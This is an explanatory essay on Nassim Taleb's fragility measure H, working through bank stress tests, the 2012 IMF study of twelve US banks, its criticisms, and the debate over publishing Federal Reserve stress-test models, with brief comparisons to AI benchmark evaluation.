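# Scaling one stressor or fixing many scenarios: Taleb's fragility test and the evaluation of AI systems

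## What did Taleb object to in bank stress tests?

A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks began running such tests on themselves in the early 1990s. Regulators began using them widely around the financial crisis of 2008, and US regulators now use the results to help set how much capital each large bank must hold.

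Nassim Taleb, a former options trader best known for *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and unforeseen events, thinks the usual stress test fails to check something important, which is whether losses accelerate as conditions worsen. In 2012, he and four economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) proposed checking this by also running the same test a little harsher and a little milder. Taleb calls a bank fragile if its losses accelerate. Like bank supervisors, people who evaluate AI systems mostly judge a system by its results on situations chosen beforehand.

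### The parts of a stress test

A stress test needs a scenario, a model, a capital ratio and a pass mark. The 2026 test by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is one example.

The scenario is a quarter-by-quarter path for the economy. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) contains two, each with values for 28 variables. The baseline is close to what private forecasters expected, and the "severely adverse" scenario is a recession. In the recession, investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk and share prices fall about 58 percent within three quarters. Unemployment climbs from 4.5 percent to 10 percent, house prices fall 30 percent and commercial property prices fall 39 percent.

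Next, a model turns the path into losses. The Federal Reserve (2026) feeds the scenario and each bank's reported financial data into its own set of models. Its *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) puts losses for the 32 banks in the test at $708 billion, including about $200 billion on credit cards. Over the nine-quarter projection, the same models have the banks earning $719 billion before losses, so earnings would keep most of the losses from reducing their capital.

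The capital ratio reflects what remains. The most closely watched version is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is a bank's best-quality capital as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. For the 32 banks together, it fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that every bank stayed above the pass mark, the regulatory minimum of 4.5 percent. First Citizens came closest to it, falling from 11.2 percent to 6.7 percent.

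### How far an AI benchmark is like this

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tasks might be exam questions, or bugs in real software for the system to fix. A tester runs the system on every task and usually reports one number, such as the share it got right.

Bank stress tests and AI benchmarks both use a fixed set of scenarios, which the designers choose in advance and score at a single level of severity each. A bank test has very few scenarios (two, in the Federal Reserve's case), while a benchmark may have thousands. In both cases, people who never saw the test run receive a headline figure, and the party being tested has a strong interest in that figure. It can affect how much capital a bank must hold, and it affects an AI developer's reputation and sales.

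A bank may also know a good deal about the test beforehand. The Federal Reserve published its 2026 scenarios in draft and took comments until December 1, 2025. It then tested banks' balance sheets as of December 31 against a recession that kept the draft's general story and severity. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that on September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek comment on scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years. Openness is reasonable when a test determines what a company must do, but it also lets a bank prepare for the particular recession in the draft, much as a public benchmark lets a developer prepare for its particular questions.

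The comparison with AI benchmarks is imperfect, since most benchmarks have no pass mark and people use them to rank systems. A larger difference is that a bank stress test uses a model to estimate losses, and the model may be wrong, whereas an AI benchmark runs the real system and records what it does. There is still serious doubt about whether the benchmark's tasks resemble the work the system will later do.

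### The objections of 2012

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, start from the failures of stress tests in the financial crisis. (The working paper carries the usual notice that its views are not the IMF's.) Some of these tests were badly designed, with poorly built scenarios, missing shocks or too few institutions. Their main example is Iceland, where stress tests were run just before the country's liquidity crisis. Taleb and colleagues think that better scenarios and models would still leave a more basic fault in place.

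Part of the problem is that testers run so few scenarios. The best-known US and European tests of the time used one baseline and one adverse scenario, as the Federal Reserve still did in 2026. Recessions can vary in so many ways that a real one will hardly ever match the scenario tested. Supervisors therefore need to know what would happen in similar scenarios at least as much as what would happen in the one tested.

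A point estimate doesn't show how quickly a bank's position would worsen under more stress. First Citizens' ratio was 6.7 percent in a scenario where unemployment peaked at 10 percent. If unemployment peaked at 11 percent instead, the ratio might fall to 6.2 percent, or it might fall to 3 percent, which is below the minimum. Comparing one year's test with the next doesn't settle the question, because the scenarios differ in kind as well as in degree, so the results aren't points on the same curve. Between 2025 and 2026, the Federal Reserve deepened the fall in share prices from 50 to 58 percent but made the fall in economic output shallower, from 7.8 to 4.6 percent. The number of banks also rose from 22 to 32.

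This would matter little if losses grew in proportion to the shock, because anyone could then work out the loss from a larger shock. Taleb and colleagues argue that in finance they often don't, and give Société Générale as an example. In January 2008 the French bank discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up an enormous unauthorised position, and it sold roughly $70 billion of stock index futures in three days. Sales on that scale pushed the price down while the bank was still selling, and the gross loss came to €6.4 billion. Ten sales of $7 billion each, over weeks or months, would have cost far less in total. A price fall can also force banks to sell, which lowers the price further and forces other banks to sell too.

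The equations in a stress test also rest on assumptions and probability distributions that may be inaccurate, and the resulting model error can grow under the extreme conditions the test is meant to examine. Taleb and colleagues warn that making models more complex, for instance to capture how trouble spreads between banks, leaves more room for error. Where losses accelerate, errors do not cancel out, because a shock somewhat harsher than the one tested adds more to the loss than a shock milder by the same amount would take away.

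Their last complaint is that officials and investors take a pass or fail result at face value, though the technicians who run the test may have a sense of how easily it would change.

David Aikman, a former Bank of England economist who now directs Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, made several of the same complaints in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), without citing Taleb. He objects to point estimates presented as certain and to pass–fail exercises with "arbitrary hurdle rates", and wants banks to report how their capital responds to a range of shocks. His main example is the Bank of England's 2021 test, in which no major British bank breached its minimum even though the scenario began with a fall in world output about seven standard deviations from the historical average. Aikman does not believe the result, and puts much of the blame on models that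 assume away fire sales and frozen funding markets.

If Aikman is right about the models, Taleb's remedy has a problem too. A model that omits fire sales will still omit them at a harsher setting, so its losses will seem to grow more steadily than they really would. Taleb and colleagues say that comparing a model's estimates with one another is safe only under certain conditions, one being that the model's bias always runs in the same direction, but someone still has to judge whether those conditions hold. AI testers have an advantage here because they can raise the pressure on the system itself.

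### Gaming and curvature

The objections so far apply even if nobody behaves badly. The 2012 paper uses an example about traders to introduce gaming, which means raising a test result without improving what the test is supposed to measure.

The example concerns value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some stated probability. If a regulator sets a bank's capital by the 5 percent figure, the regulator may miss a trade that goes badly wrong in an event with a 4 percent probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trade earns $1 million in 96 cases out of 100 and loses $50 million in the other four. At the 5 percent mark it shows a profit of $1 million, so the regulator sees no risk, even though the trade loses a little over $1 million on average. The trader may want it anyway because, as Taleb and colleagues point out, a good year brings a large bonus and a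 disastrous year cannot bring a negative one.

It is a good example of gaming, but it concerns a capital rule based on value at risk, which involves no stress scenario. Taleb and colleagues offer it only as one more reason why losses may accelerate, after the size of positions and the feedback between markets. They add in a footnote that testing slightly above and below the 5 percent level could reveal the hidden risk.

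People often confuse two arguments against fixed tests. The gaming argument is about incentives, and it applies only if the tested party knows the numbers, can act on them and gains by doing so. It is much weaker if the scenario stays secret until the balance sheets are in.

The curvature argument concerns how quickly losses grow as stress increases, and it applies even when banks are honest and the test is secret. Two banks might each lose four percentage points from their capital ratios when unemployment is 10 percent. At 11 percent, one loses four and a half points and the other loses eight. A test at 10 percent gives them the same mark. A scaled test would separate them, because the tester applies one stressor (here, unemployment) at several severity levels and plots the outcome against the level. Taleb and colleagues summarize the bend in that response curve as a single number, H. Testing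 at several levels will not necessarily stop gaming, though, since a bank can prepare for three published levels as well as for one.

A popular summary, citing the 2012 paper and a 2016 seminar at the Bank of England, has Taleb saying that stress tests based on arbitrary numbers can be gamed, and that a better method is to take one test and scale it up. The summary describes the paper's argument about scaling fairly, but its claim about gaming is much stronger than anything in the paper. The trader's 4 percent is about as close as the paper comes to that claim.

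The seminar offers even less support. According to the Bank of England's (2016) abstract for the February 18 talk, Taleb spoke first about why ordinary statistics fail when rare extreme events dominate the data, then about how to detect fragility in portfolios. The abstract defines fragility as "anything that is harmed by volatility" and states that fragility can be measured even though the risk of extreme events cannot. It doesn't mention gaming or stress tests, though Taleb may have made the point during the talk.

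*Nassim Taleb at SFI* (Turner, 2014) gives a more detailed, though second-hand, account of an earlier talk in the form of a listener's notes. According to the notes, Taleb objected to stress tests that use the worst past case as their benchmark, and mentioned Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that went out of business shortly after passing one. He recommended instead running three stress tests and working out how fast the harm accelerates as conditions get worse, which is the curvature argument again. The notes include no accusation that Dexia or any other bank had gamed its test.

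This evidence clearly supports attributing the curvature argument to Taleb. The gaming argument may be just as sound, but it needs separate evidence about how banks and developers behave, and attributing it to Taleb adds little support.

AI appears nowhere in the paper, the abstract or Turner's notes. Taleb and colleagues apply their measure to bank capital and public debt, and suggest that it could be used wherever people stress-test a system. Applying it to AI extends their idea. A tester could, for example, cause failures in a growing share of an AI system's tool calls (its requests to other software, such as a search engine or a database) and measure how quickly its work gets worse. Would such a test reveal weaknesses that a benchmark score hides, and would it be harder to game?

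## How does scaling one stressor measure fragility?

In *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, Taleb (2012) explains fragility with a story from rabbinical literature. A king swears in anger that he will crush his son with a large stone. Once calm, he doesn't want to, but a king who breaks his oath is unfit to rule. His adviser suggests cutting the stone into pebbles and pelting the boy with those.

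A stone does far more harm than pebbles of the same total weight, so harm must grow faster than weight. Taleb finds the same pattern in car crashes, where hitting a wall once at 50 miles per hour does more damage than hitting it ten times at 5. Similarly, if 90,000 cars use the roads in one hour and 110,000 in the next, drivers lose more time than if 100,000 had used them in each hour, although the total number of cars is the same.

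Taleb also thinks that anything fragile has to respond this way. Small shocks vastly outnumber large ones. The earth has about 8,000 tremors a day below magnitude 2, and they do no harm. A coffee cup takes many light knocks, and if each did damage in proportion to its force, the cup would have broken long ago. A fragile thing that is still unbroken must therefore be nearly immune to small shocks and disproportionately damaged by large ones.

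The argument doesn't always hold. A tyre wears down roughly in proportion to the distance driven and still lasts for years, and a new bank hasn't yet been through the thousands of small shocks that might have ruined a weak one. A tester therefore has to measure whether losses accelerate instead of assuming that they do.

### Three results and one number

It takes at least three points to see whether a line bends. Taleb and colleagues start from the scenario that the stress tester has already chosen, add a milder version and a harsher one, and compare the results:

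H = [f(a − d) + f(a + d)]/2 − f(a)

Here a is the severity of the original test, and d is how far the milder and harsher levels each are from a. The response curve is f, so f(a) is the outcome at severity a, such as a bank's capital ratio after the recession. H is the average of the outcomes at the milder and harsher levels minus the outcome at a.

Taleb and colleagues set the step to the stressor's mean deviation or a multiple of it. If growth in four years was 0, 1, 3 and 4 percent, the mean is 2 percent and the distances from it are 2, 1, 1 and 2 points, so the mean deviation is 1.5 percentage points. A step of one mean deviation is therefore a change of ordinary size for that stressor.

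*Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, a technical appendix to Taleb's book *Antifragile*, gives the example of a government that expects unemployment to average 9 percent and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. At 8 percent unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, but at 10 percent it would be 550 billion. If deficits count as negative numbers, the average of these two outcomes is −312.5 billion. Subtracting the forecast of −200 billion gives an H of −112.5 billion.

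That figure is the amount that uncertainty about unemployment adds to the expected deficit. Suppose unemployment is equally likely to be 8 or 10 percent. It still averages 9 percent, but the average deficit is 312.5 billion instead of 200 billion. The government should therefore expect a deficit 112.5 billion larger, even though its unemployment forecast was right on average.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality (1906). For a concave response, the average of the outcomes is never better than the outcome at the average level of stress. H is the gap between those two when the stressor has two equally likely values, a − d and a + d. A negative H means that variation hurts on balance, because the harsher level worsens the outcome more than the milder level improves it. If the curve is concave over the whole range, wider swings hurt more than narrow ones.

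The sign of H that indicates fragility depends on what f measures. It is negative for capital, where more is better, and positive for debt, where more is worse. Taleb calls the opposite case, in which variation helps on balance, antifragile.

A straight line gives an H of zero however steep it is, because the result improves at the milder level by as much as it worsens at the harsher level. Taleb and colleagues call such an outcome "robust", which is misleading, since a bank that loses three points of its capital ratio with every step has an H of zero and may be insolvent after two steps. H can therefore supplement the ordinary test result but can't replace it.

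### The definition of fragility

H is a quick way to detect fragility, but *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) formally defines fragility as the sensitivity of the tail shortfall to the spread of outcomes.

They begin with a breaking point, K, such as the capital ratio at which a bank fails. The tail shortfall measures how much harm lies beyond K. To compute it, take every outcome worse than K, multiply its distance from the centre of the distribution by its probability, and add up the results. The spread is the same sum for all outcomes on the bad side of the centre, including the ones that don't reach K. Fragility, V, is the rate at which the tail shortfall rises as the spread rises:

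V = ∂ξ/∂s⁻

where ξ is the tail shortfall and s⁻ is the spread on the bad side. For a bell curve with K two standard deviations below the centre, widening the curve by 10 percent raises the tail shortfall by about 56 percent. A modest mistake about how variable the world is can therefore become a large mistake about how much harm to expect beyond the breaking point.

Taleb and Douady use the shortfall because the probability of breaking doesn't measure how bad the break is. They measure spread by average distances because the standard deviation can be infinite if extreme events are common enough. They also point out that fragility depends on K, so one investment may be more fragile than another at a moderate loss but much less fragile at an extreme one.

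Nobody knows the full distribution of outcomes for a bank, or for a cup. But a tester can often find out how the bank or the cup responds to an outside stressor, and what Taleb and Douady call the fragility transfer theorem links that response to the definition. Let X be the condition that varies, with low values being bad, and let Y = φ(X) be the outcome. Y is more fragile than X if, and only if,

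∫ W(x) φ″(x) dx < 0

where the integral covers the bad side of the centre. The second derivative φ″ is negative wherever the response curve is concave. W is a weight that depends on K and on the distribution of X. (Taleb and Douady write this weight as H too, which is confusing.) If K is far enough from the centre, W is positive throughout the bad tail, so concavity there makes the outcome more fragile. On a bell curve, "far enough" means about 1.6 standard deviations below the centre.

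A downward bend in the tail pushes extreme outcomes further out but leaves ordinary ones unchanged, so any extra variation does more damage beyond K. Near the centre, where W is negative, a bend raises the overall spread by a larger proportion than it raises the tail shortfall, so it can lower the measured fragility. This is a good reason to compute H around a severe scenario rather than normal conditions.

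Taleb and Douady also use H as a ratio. They divide the average at the two outer levels by the result in the middle, and they apply it to tail shortfalls, which are harms. A ratio of 1 then means a straight line, and a ratio clearly above 1 means fragility. *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up* has figures that fit this form. On a bell curve, the probability of an outcome beyond three standard deviations rises by 60 percent if the standard deviation is 5 percent larger, and falls by 40 percent if it is 5 percent smaller. The average of 1.6 and 0.6 is 1.1, so the ratio is 1.1. (The appendix puts the resulting underestimate at about 20 percent, apparently because it doesn't halve the difference.)

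In the full procedure, a tester first checks which inputs materially affect the outcome. If the risk assessment treats any of these as a known constant, the tester should stop and declare the risk "grossly mismeasured". Otherwise, the tester computes the ratio for each input and notes any ratio far from 1.

### Can a wrong model give the right H?

A bank's response curve comes from a model, and the model may be wrong. Taleb and colleagues compare such a model to a faulty tape measure, which will give the wrong height for a child but can still show whether the child is growing if the same tape is used every time.

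The analogy covers less than it seems to. Growth is a difference between two measurements, whereas H depends on whether the differences are themselves growing. It is also easy to work out what a model's errors do to H. If the model's outcome is the true outcome plus an error, then the model's H is the true H plus the H of the error. An error that stays the same at every level has an H of zero and does no harm, and neither does one that grows in a straight line. An error that accelerates distorts the result. The capital ratios in this table are invented:

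| | Milder | Tested level | Harsher | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capital ratio | 6 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Model that is always 2 points too high | 8 | 6 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Model that omits fire sales | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Model that is too gloomy when conditions are mild and too cheerful when they are harsh | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The model that is always 2 points too high still gets H exactly right, as in the tape measure example. The model without fire sales is wrong by 0, 1 and 3 points. Because the losses it leaves out accelerate, its results don't show the bank's fragility.

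In a footnote, Taleb and colleagues say that the distribution of losses should have a single peak, the model's bias should not change sign, and the higher differences, which describe how the bend changes from one step to the next, should not have opposite signs. A single peak is unlikely if outcomes fall into two clusters, for instance because a government rescues a bank in some severe recessions and lets it fail in others. The model that overestimates losses in mild conditions and underestimates them in harsh ones breaks the condition about bias. But a bias that keeps its sign isn't enough to make H reliable, since the model without fire sales never overestimates losses and still misses the whole bend.

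Taleb and Douady call related failures "paradoxical effects". As a distribution widens, its bad tail may fatten for a while and then shrink again, which makes the measured fragility too high. The reverse can also happen, producing an underestimate that they call dangerous. They believe that any one of three assumptions about the regularity of the distributions will normally rule out such effects.

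They also concede that their method can't detect a variable that is missing from the model, such as the risk that the other party to a contract will default. They aren't very worried about this because they think modellers tend to include too much rather than too little. But that reasoning doesn't apply to fire sales, which Aikman thinks supervisors' models assume away.

The tape-measure argument therefore works when a model is off by a steady amount, but it is unreliable when the model leaves out whatever makes losses accelerate. A tester would need some independent knowledge of how banks fail to tell which kind of model they have.

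### Twelve American banks

Taleb and colleagues tried H on 12 large US banks, identified only by number. They modeled each bank under a single scenario for 2012 to 2016, in which the economy barely grew and cumulative growth fell 10 percentage points short of the IMF's forecast. They put the chance of such a slump at about 4 percent, based on the record of advanced economies from 1980 to 2010. They added a 20 percent fall in house prices and trading losses of about 1.5 percent of total assets in 2012 and 1 percent in 2013. In the model, the banks could rebuild their capital only from profits.

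The outcome was the tier 1 capital ratio, a slightly broader version of the ratio in the Federal Reserve's tests. Taleb and colleagues then improved or worsened one stressor at a time, by one and by two mean deviations. For GDP growth, one mean deviation was 1.5 percentage points over the whole period.

Bank 1 is their worked example. The original scenario cut its capital ratio by 9.60 points and left it with 1.639 percent. With growth one step better the ratio was 2.835 percent, and with growth one step worse it was 0.373 percent. (Their footnote calls the step a standard deviation, but their table of results gives it as a mean deviation.) The calculation is:

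H = (2.835 + 0.373)/2 − 1.639 = 1.604 − 1.639 = −0.035

The milder recession leaves the bank with about 1.20 points more capital than the middle one, and the harsher recession leaves it with about 1.27 points less. H is half the difference between those two changes. The ratio form would give 1.604/1.639, or 0.98, which is below 1 even though the bank is fragile, because the ratio is computed on capital, where higher is better, rather than on a shortfall, where higher is worse. The ratio also becomes useless as the middle value approaches zero, which is when a bank supervisor most needs an answer.

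An H of −0.035 is tiny. Taleb and colleagues recommend judging H against a bank's capital, and here it is about 2 percent of what Bank 1 has left. The steepness of the curve matters far more than its bend. The bank's capital ratio is only 1.639 percent in the original scenario, and each further step lowers it by more than a percentage point, so after two steps it is about −1 percent. A supervisor would learn this by running the harsher scenario, whatever the value of H.

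Across the group, H was negative in most cases and ranked the banks very differently from the ordinary test. Bank 6 had the second-largest fall in capital, 15.07 points, but by H it was only eighth most fragile under the GDP shock and tenth when several stressors worsened together. Bank 3 was seventh by the ordinary test but first and second by H under those two conditions.

Taleb and colleagues write that the rank order "tends to be consistent", with several exceptions. That seems generous, because the rank correlation between the ordinary test and H, calculated from the ranks they publish, is 0.24 for the GDP shock and 0.15 for the combined one. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1 and unrelated ones about 0. H clearly measures something that the ordinary test doesn't, but the low correlations can't show that it's something useful.

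A supervisor who looked only at H would worry least about Bank 11, even though its capital ratio fell by 13.31 points, the fourth-largest fall. Under the GDP shock, its H was slightly positive and the best of all 12 banks. Taleb and colleagues attribute such results to shrinking balance sheets. As a bank writes off bad loans, it has fewer assets to hold capital against, which softens the effect of further losses.

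Some of the model's curvature also comes from its assumptions. Funding costs rise faster as a bank's capital gets low, and the bank can pass only half of the increase on to its customers. Weak banks also lend less, which slows the economy and hurts the banks again. Taleb and colleagues say the assumption about funding costs reflects empirical evidence, and it may well be right. Even so, the negative values of H partly restate what the modellers already believed about funding. Taleb and colleagues think H can also reveal unintended curvature, which would point either to a real effect or to a fault in the model.

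### Taking bigger steps

The effect of a bigger step follows from a standard approximation. Near the tested level,

f(a ± d) ≈ f(a) ± d·f′(a) + (d²/2)·f″(a)

In the average of the milder and harsher outcomes, the terms with the slope f′ cancel. Subtracting f(a) leaves H ≈ (d²/2)·f″(a), so H grows with the square of the step. If the response curve is quadratic, doubling the step multiplies H by exactly four. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, derive the same relation and warn that the second derivative is a poor guide to H when the step is wide. (Two of their equations have a minus sign that conflicts with their own definition, but the square is right.)

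A departure from the factor of four means that the bend is not uniform. Taleb and colleagues' figures for two steps in each direction show where each bank's curve bends. The middle columns below give the fall in the capital ratio, in percentage points, for each further loss of 1.5 points of growth, starting from two steps milder than the original scenario.

| | From 2 steps milder to 1 | From 1 step milder to the scenario | From the scenario to 1 step harsher | From 1 step harsher to 2 | H, one step | H, two steps |
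|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.35 | −0.035 | −0.141 |
| Bank 3 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.86 | 2.15 | −0.294 | −0.863 |
| Bank 4 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.14 | −0.019 | −0.230 |
| Bank 11 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.63 | 1.59 | +0.025 | +0.097 |

From one step to two, Bank 1's H quadruples from −0.035 to −0.141, almost exactly as a quadratic's would. Bank 4's H grows about twelvefold, from −0.019 to −0.230. Bank 4 loses about 0.8 points with each drop in growth until the last, when it loses 1.14, so its losses increase sharply only after the first step. It is the seventh most fragile of the 12 banks at one step and the fourth at two. Bank 3's curve bends most sharply at the original scenario, and its H only triples.

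Calculating H at only one step size would have missed Bank 4, which is probably the paper's best argument for scaling a test further than seems necessary. Taleb and colleagues advise testers to choose a step large enough to reach the point where they suspect the curve bends, and to repeat the test at other severities. They give no rule for when to stop, since the curve may have almost any shape. In Taleb and Douady's example, a bank has run a stress test with a 15 percent fall in the stock market. They would ask the bank for results at 10 and 20 percent, and then suggest trying 25 and 30.

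The size of the step also matters for comparisons, as the same paper's study of public debt in seven unnamed countries shows. Taleb and colleagues assumed that growth from 2012 to 2016 would be 2 percentage points a year lower than forecast, then raised and lowered it by one or two mean deviations. H was positive for every country, which is unfavorable for debt. Country G ranked fifth in extra debt in the central scenario, at 23.7 percent of GDP, but had the largest H, at 2.1 for a step of one mean deviation and 8.5 for a step of two. Country A had the lowest values, 0.3 and 1.1.

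Those numbers are less striking for two reasons. Arithmetic alone produces some bend, because slow growth shrinks the GDP in the denominator of the debt ratio, and the effect compounds from year to year. The step size also differed between countries, because each country's step was the mean deviation of its own growth. A country whose growth was twice as volatile as another's would have four times the H on an identical curve. H therefore mixes the shape of the curve with the variability of the stressor, which may be what a finance ministry wants, since volatile growth is a real danger to it.

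Very large steps bring a different difficulty, because harm stops growing once a thing has broken. Suppose a cup breaks at a force of 10 and scores 1 if whole and 0 if broken. At a force of 8 with a step of 1, nothing breaks and H is zero. With a step of 3, the harsher knock breaks the cup and H is −0.5. At a force of 12 with a step of 3, the cup survives only the milder knock and H is +0.5. By this measure the cup benefits from variation, which is true in a way, since only a lighter knock could save it. The same can happen with any score that has a floor, including an AI system's.

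### Has anyone checked H against real failures?

In *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, a letter to *Nature* about Michael Shermer's review of *Antifragile*, Taleb insists that the relation between fragility, curvature and sensitivity to disorder is mathematical, whereas Shermer had implied that it came from empirical data. Taleb adds that measuring an item's fragility requires knowing only whether it is accelerating towards harm, not its history or statistics.

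Taleb is right about the mathematics. If losses accelerate as a stressor grows, variation in that stressor raises the average loss, and data about banks can't overturn that. But it is an empirical question whether the fragility measure H that a particular model produces for a particular bank is related to how that bank will do in a crisis.

In the IMF paper, Taleb and colleagues compare the ranking by H with the ranking by the ordinary stress test, but not with later failures, rescues or losses. They don't name the banks, so an outsider can't easily make that comparison. Taleb and Douady state that their heuristic "outperforms all other commonly used measures of risk", including stress tests, but they report no test of this claim.

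It wouldn't be hard to test H fairly by computing it for many banks from their 2006 accounts and checking whether those with the worst values did worse in the crisis than their ordinary stress-test results would have suggested. *Stress testing* (Montesi, Nicastro and Papiro, 2015) reports a similar check of a different model, using Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Northern Rock. Three famous disasters can't show how often a method would raise a false alarm about a sound bank, but there doesn't seem to be even that much evidence for H.

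The IMF, which the G-20 countries had asked in 2009 to develop standard measures of tail risk, gave H some publicity. In *Tail Risks*, Loukoianova (2013), one of Taleb's co-authors, presented H to a conference on the G-20's data gaps as a possible addition to stress testing, without any new results. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists about thirty works that cite *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, on subjects including railways, cryptocurrencies, forestry and a banknote factory. None of the titles mentions a comparison of H with bank failures, although a title is weak evidence of what a paper contains.

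### Later uses and objections

Researchers have applied the formula most in medicine. Taleb and West apply it to cancer treatment, where the doctor controls the variation. Instead of giving the same dose twice, a doctor could give 120 percent of it and then 80 percent. The total is unchanged, but if each increase in dose does more damage to the tumour than the last, the uneven schedule does more damage overall.

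Taleb and West use the example of an S-shaped curve, which bends upward at low doses and downward at high ones. With the values they choose, the switch comes at a dose of about 9.8 (in arbitrary units). Uneven dosing helps below that dose and brings no extra benefit above it, so whether variation helps or hurts depends on the dose. They suggest estimating the bend by titration, which means varying the dose and observing what happens. This avoids much of the problem of wrong models, because the curve comes from the real response.

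Engineers have adopted the broader idea. *Antifragility in complex dynamical systems* (2024), a review of natural and technical systems, distinguishes three sources of antifragility: the curvature of a system's own response, signals from its environment, and feedback control that a designer adds.

Most of the published argument is about antifragility rather than H. *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications for the Practice of Risk* (Aven, 2015) examines how antifragility relates to ordinary risk management and is largely favourable to the idea. Aven thinks it makes an important contribution by drawing attention to how risk and performance change over time, and to the need for some variation and risk to improve later performance.

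Kovalenko and Sornette (2012) criticize the idea of antifragility in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*. They argue that a supposedly antifragile system profits from one kind of stressor and remains vulnerable to others. Their main example is the put option, a contract that pays its owner when the price of an asset falls. The owner gains from a crash, but only if the seller of the option can pay. Before 2008, banks bought large amounts of similar protection from the insurer AIG against losses on mortgage securities. The claims overwhelmed AIG, and the banks got their money because the US government stepped in.

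Kovalenko and Sornette give another example from the crash of October 1987. By then, more than a third of US institutional investors were using a strategy that imitated put options by selling shares as prices fell. The strategy could work for a few investors at a time, but when a large part of the market used it at once, the selling pushed prices down further and set off more selling. They also complain that Taleb's antifragile examples, such as artisans, produce much less than their fragile counterparts, such as industry. They conclude that "antifragility does not exist".

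That conclusion is too strong under the mathematical definition. Taleb and West limit antifragility to a single variable and a specific range of variation, and Taleb and Douady likewise treat fragility as a response to a given source of stress. An option can therefore be antifragile to share prices and fragile to its seller's default without contradiction. The complaint about productivity doesn't apply to H, which doesn't measure how much a system produces.

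Kovalenko and Sornette have a strong case against judging a whole bank by one H. Bank 6 looks fairly safe under the GDP shock but has the worst H of the 12 when the stressor is trading income. A tester can discover this by varying trading income as well. AIG is a harder case, because the buyers of its protection thought its default inconceivable, and a tester who agreed would have had no reason to use it as a stressor.

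## How are fixed tests gamed, by banks and by AI developers?

A tester can miss a danger by accident, as AIG's customers did. But a bank that knows how its supervisor will test it can also choose risks that the test won't measure, and an AI developer can do much the same with a benchmark. The evidence of such gaming is stronger for AI benchmarks than for banks, where it is mostly informed predictions.

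### Preparing for a known recession

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's board proposed publishing the models it uses to estimate banks' losses in its recession scenario. Michael Barr, one of its governors, voted against the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would buy riskier assets wherever the models understate the risk, adjust their balance sheets to look safer, and take out temporary hedges that they couldn't realistically maintain in a crisis.

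Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the Federal Reserve's model a severe recession destroys 6 percent of the value of two kinds of loan. A bank estimates from its own records that it would lose 6 percent on one kind and 10 percent on the other, which also pays more interest. If the bank moves $10 billion from the safer kind to the riskier kind, its projected losses stay the same and its projected income rises, so it does better in the test, but it would lose an extra $400 million in a real recession.

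To do this deliberately, the bank has to be able to predict the model's output. According to a memo on the proposal, the Federal Reserve (2025) would publish the equations, variables and coefficients of each model, along with its limitations. Before making a purchase, a bank could then work out how it would change the bank's test result.

Adjusting the balance sheet, which Barr calls window dressing, requires knowing which date the test will use. The 2026 test used balance sheets as of December 31, so a bank could in principle have sold risky securities in late December and bought them back in January. The draft scenarios came out on October 24, which gave banks almost ten weeks to prepare.

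A hedge can fit the scenario even more closely. If a bank knows that share prices will fall 58 percent in the test, it can buy protection that covers only the first 60 percent of any fall. This costs less than full protection and works just as well in the test.

Barr also worries that if every bank does this, they might all crowd into assets that score well under the published models. They might also neglect their own risk analysis, because the Federal Reserve's models determine the test results. Gaming could then give the whole banking system the same weakness.

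Barr is forecasting all of this, and he names no bank that has done it. His best evidence is that the board acknowledged in its own proposal that gaming would increase, though it did not try to estimate the effect on capital.

The 2026 results are weak evidence of whether banks game the test. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the Federal Reserve reformed the system in 2020. Gaming would produce this result, but so would an easier test, and Barr had described the draft scenario as one of the less stressful ones. A convincing study would compare banks' holdings shortly before and after the test date, in years with and without advance publication.

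### The argument over publishing the test

The main argument for publication is that the test has the force of a rule, and a bank can't challenge a calculation it can't see. When the Federal Reserve (2025) announced the proposals, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, objected to capital requirements "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American Bankers Association, also quotes her complaints about large swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process.

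Publication might also improve the models and scenarios through public feedback, as Christopher Waller, another governor, expected (Waller, 2025).

Banks had long pressed for this. Hintze (2026), in *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’*, notes that Randal Quarles, Bowman's predecessor from 2017 to 2021, had also argued for it within the Federal Reserve. Trade groups sued in December 2024, and Bowman said the board had promised more transparency partly to avoid litigation.

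Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, opposed the changes. Banking Dive quotes her as saying, "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide."

Barr wanted the stress test to stop determining banks' capital requirements. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that under his plan, supervisors would set capital separately and tailor it more closely to each bank's condition. A test that sets no requirement is less like a rule, so this would weaken the due-process argument, and it would also give banks less reason to game the test. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, told Banking Dive that Barr's approach was poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

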